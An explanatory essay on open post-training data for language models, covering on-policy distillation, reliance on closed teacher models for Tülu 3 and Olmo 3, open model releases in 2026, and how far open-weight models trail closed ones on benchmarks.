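Ordinary distillation has a weakness that reinforcement learning avoids. The student trains on text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues studied in 2023, lets the student write the answer and has the teacher score every token. The loss on an answer $y$ from the student is

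$$\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Suppose the student has written "Bread goes stale in the fridge because it" and gives the next word, "dries", a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives it 0.05. Choosing that word adds $\log 10 = 2.30$ to the loss. A good teacher would rarely write that sentence, so a file of its answers would seldom correct the mistake. A checkable reward gives one verdict for the whole answer, whereas this method gives feedback on every word.

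Open projects can't publish a dataset like this in the usual way, because the answers change with every update to the student, but they can publish the prompts and name the teacher. The teacher also has to return probabilities for text it didn't generate, which in practice favours open-weight teachers over commercial ones.

Training for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, goes further in the same direction. The Allen Institute's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (1 December 2026) describes a fully open research agent with 4 billion parameters, trained entirely in simulated search environments. Much of what another team needs from such a project is the environments and tasks, because the model produces its own examples by working in them.

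### Open data from closed teachers

Both recipes depend on models whose training data is private. GPT-4o wrote prompts and answers for Tülu 3 and judged its preference pairs. In the Olmo 3 recipe, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the reasoning traces, and Qwen 3 models wrote the delta pairs. GPT-4.1 judged other pairs and wrote tests for code.

Anyone can still download the finished examples, search them, remove some and retrain, but they can't find out why the teacher model answered as it did. The Olmo team had to delete traces that mentioned other developers or reflected Chinese political values, which shows that a teacher passes on more than its skill at maths, and filters catch only what someone thought to look for. A teacher may also have memorised a benchmark and reword one of its questions when asked to invent a problem, which a search for eight-token matches would miss.

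Making new data with the same recipe is harder if the teacher is a commercial service, because the company can change or withdraw the model. Open-weight models avoid this problem, and they also seem good enough to replace closed models as judges. When the Tülu 3 team had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, DPO on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 57.3 and DPO on Llama 3.1 405B's gave 57.2. The team chose GPT-4o because it was cheaper and easier to use.

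A fully open model can also work as a teacher. In Ichinose and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B did about as well on WildBench after learning from Olmo 3 7B's answers as after learning from Gemma 3 27B's. The Olmo team also used the previous Olmo to write training tasks about long documents. But Olmo 3 had learned from Qwen and DeepSeek, so private data still indirectly influences its students. Checkable rewards avoid this dependence more fully, since the correct answer to a sum doesn't come from another company's model, although Olmo 3 Think needed a couple of million traces from other models before it reached that stage.

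### Open releases in 2026

No larger successor to Olmo 3 had appeared by early December 2026. The newest Olmo-style release, described in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, is a set of five base models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, intended for studying how models learn. In the October 2026 lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert still lists Olmo 3 as the latest of the key fully open models for research.

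Other groups have published complete recipes since. Instella-MoE, released by the chip company AMD in September, has 16 billion parameters but uses 2.8 billion for each token. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the release of its data mixtures and of checkpoints from SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The model's Think version averages 73.2, which matches or beats open-weight models with a similar number of active parameters. That average isn't directly comparable with Olmo 3's, which covers a different set of tests. The Swiss Apertus project released all its training data in October, including its preference pairs (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

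NVIDIA releases a good amount of the data for its Nemotron models but not all of it, and Lambert calls them the prime example of this middle ground. Olmo 3's SFT data includes 113,777 coding prompts from the published part. Nemotron Nano 9B v2 averages 67.4 on the Olmo team's 17 tests and Olmo 3 7B Think averages 67.1, so the fully open model performs about as well as this partly open rival. *Puro-2B* (2026) lists Hugging Face's SmolLM3 among the projects with public data mixtures and reproducible settings. SmolLM3's post-training used SFT and preference data but no reinforcement learning.

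Other teams reuse the data. *SwaFlow* (November 2026) studies an unconventional kind of language model. It used Olmo 3's pre-training mixture and fine-tuned its final models on Dolci's Instruct examples, so the team did not have to build its own chat dataset.

### The gap between open weights and closed models

Most discussion of "open" models concerns open weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares release dates using a common index of benchmark scores. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model available to the public, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

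The measured lag depends on the method. By Raschka's count, Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out and grew by a day every day afterwards. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model for a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to the lag users would notice on new problems. All of these methods leave out unreleased models.

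These lags don't measure the effect of open data, because the developers of the leading open-weight models don't publish their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, requires. The three-month lag of Moonshot's Kimi reflects differences between two companies' private data, computing power and methods.

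Differences in model size also make it hard to compare the data. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and the largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion, so a fully open model could trail far behind even if its data were just as good. The comparison between Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct avoids this problem because both use the same base model, but it dates from 2024, before reasoning traces and long reinforcement learning runs became standard. To repeat it today, someone would have to post-train one strong base model twice, once on the best open data and once on a leading company's private data, which only that company could supply.
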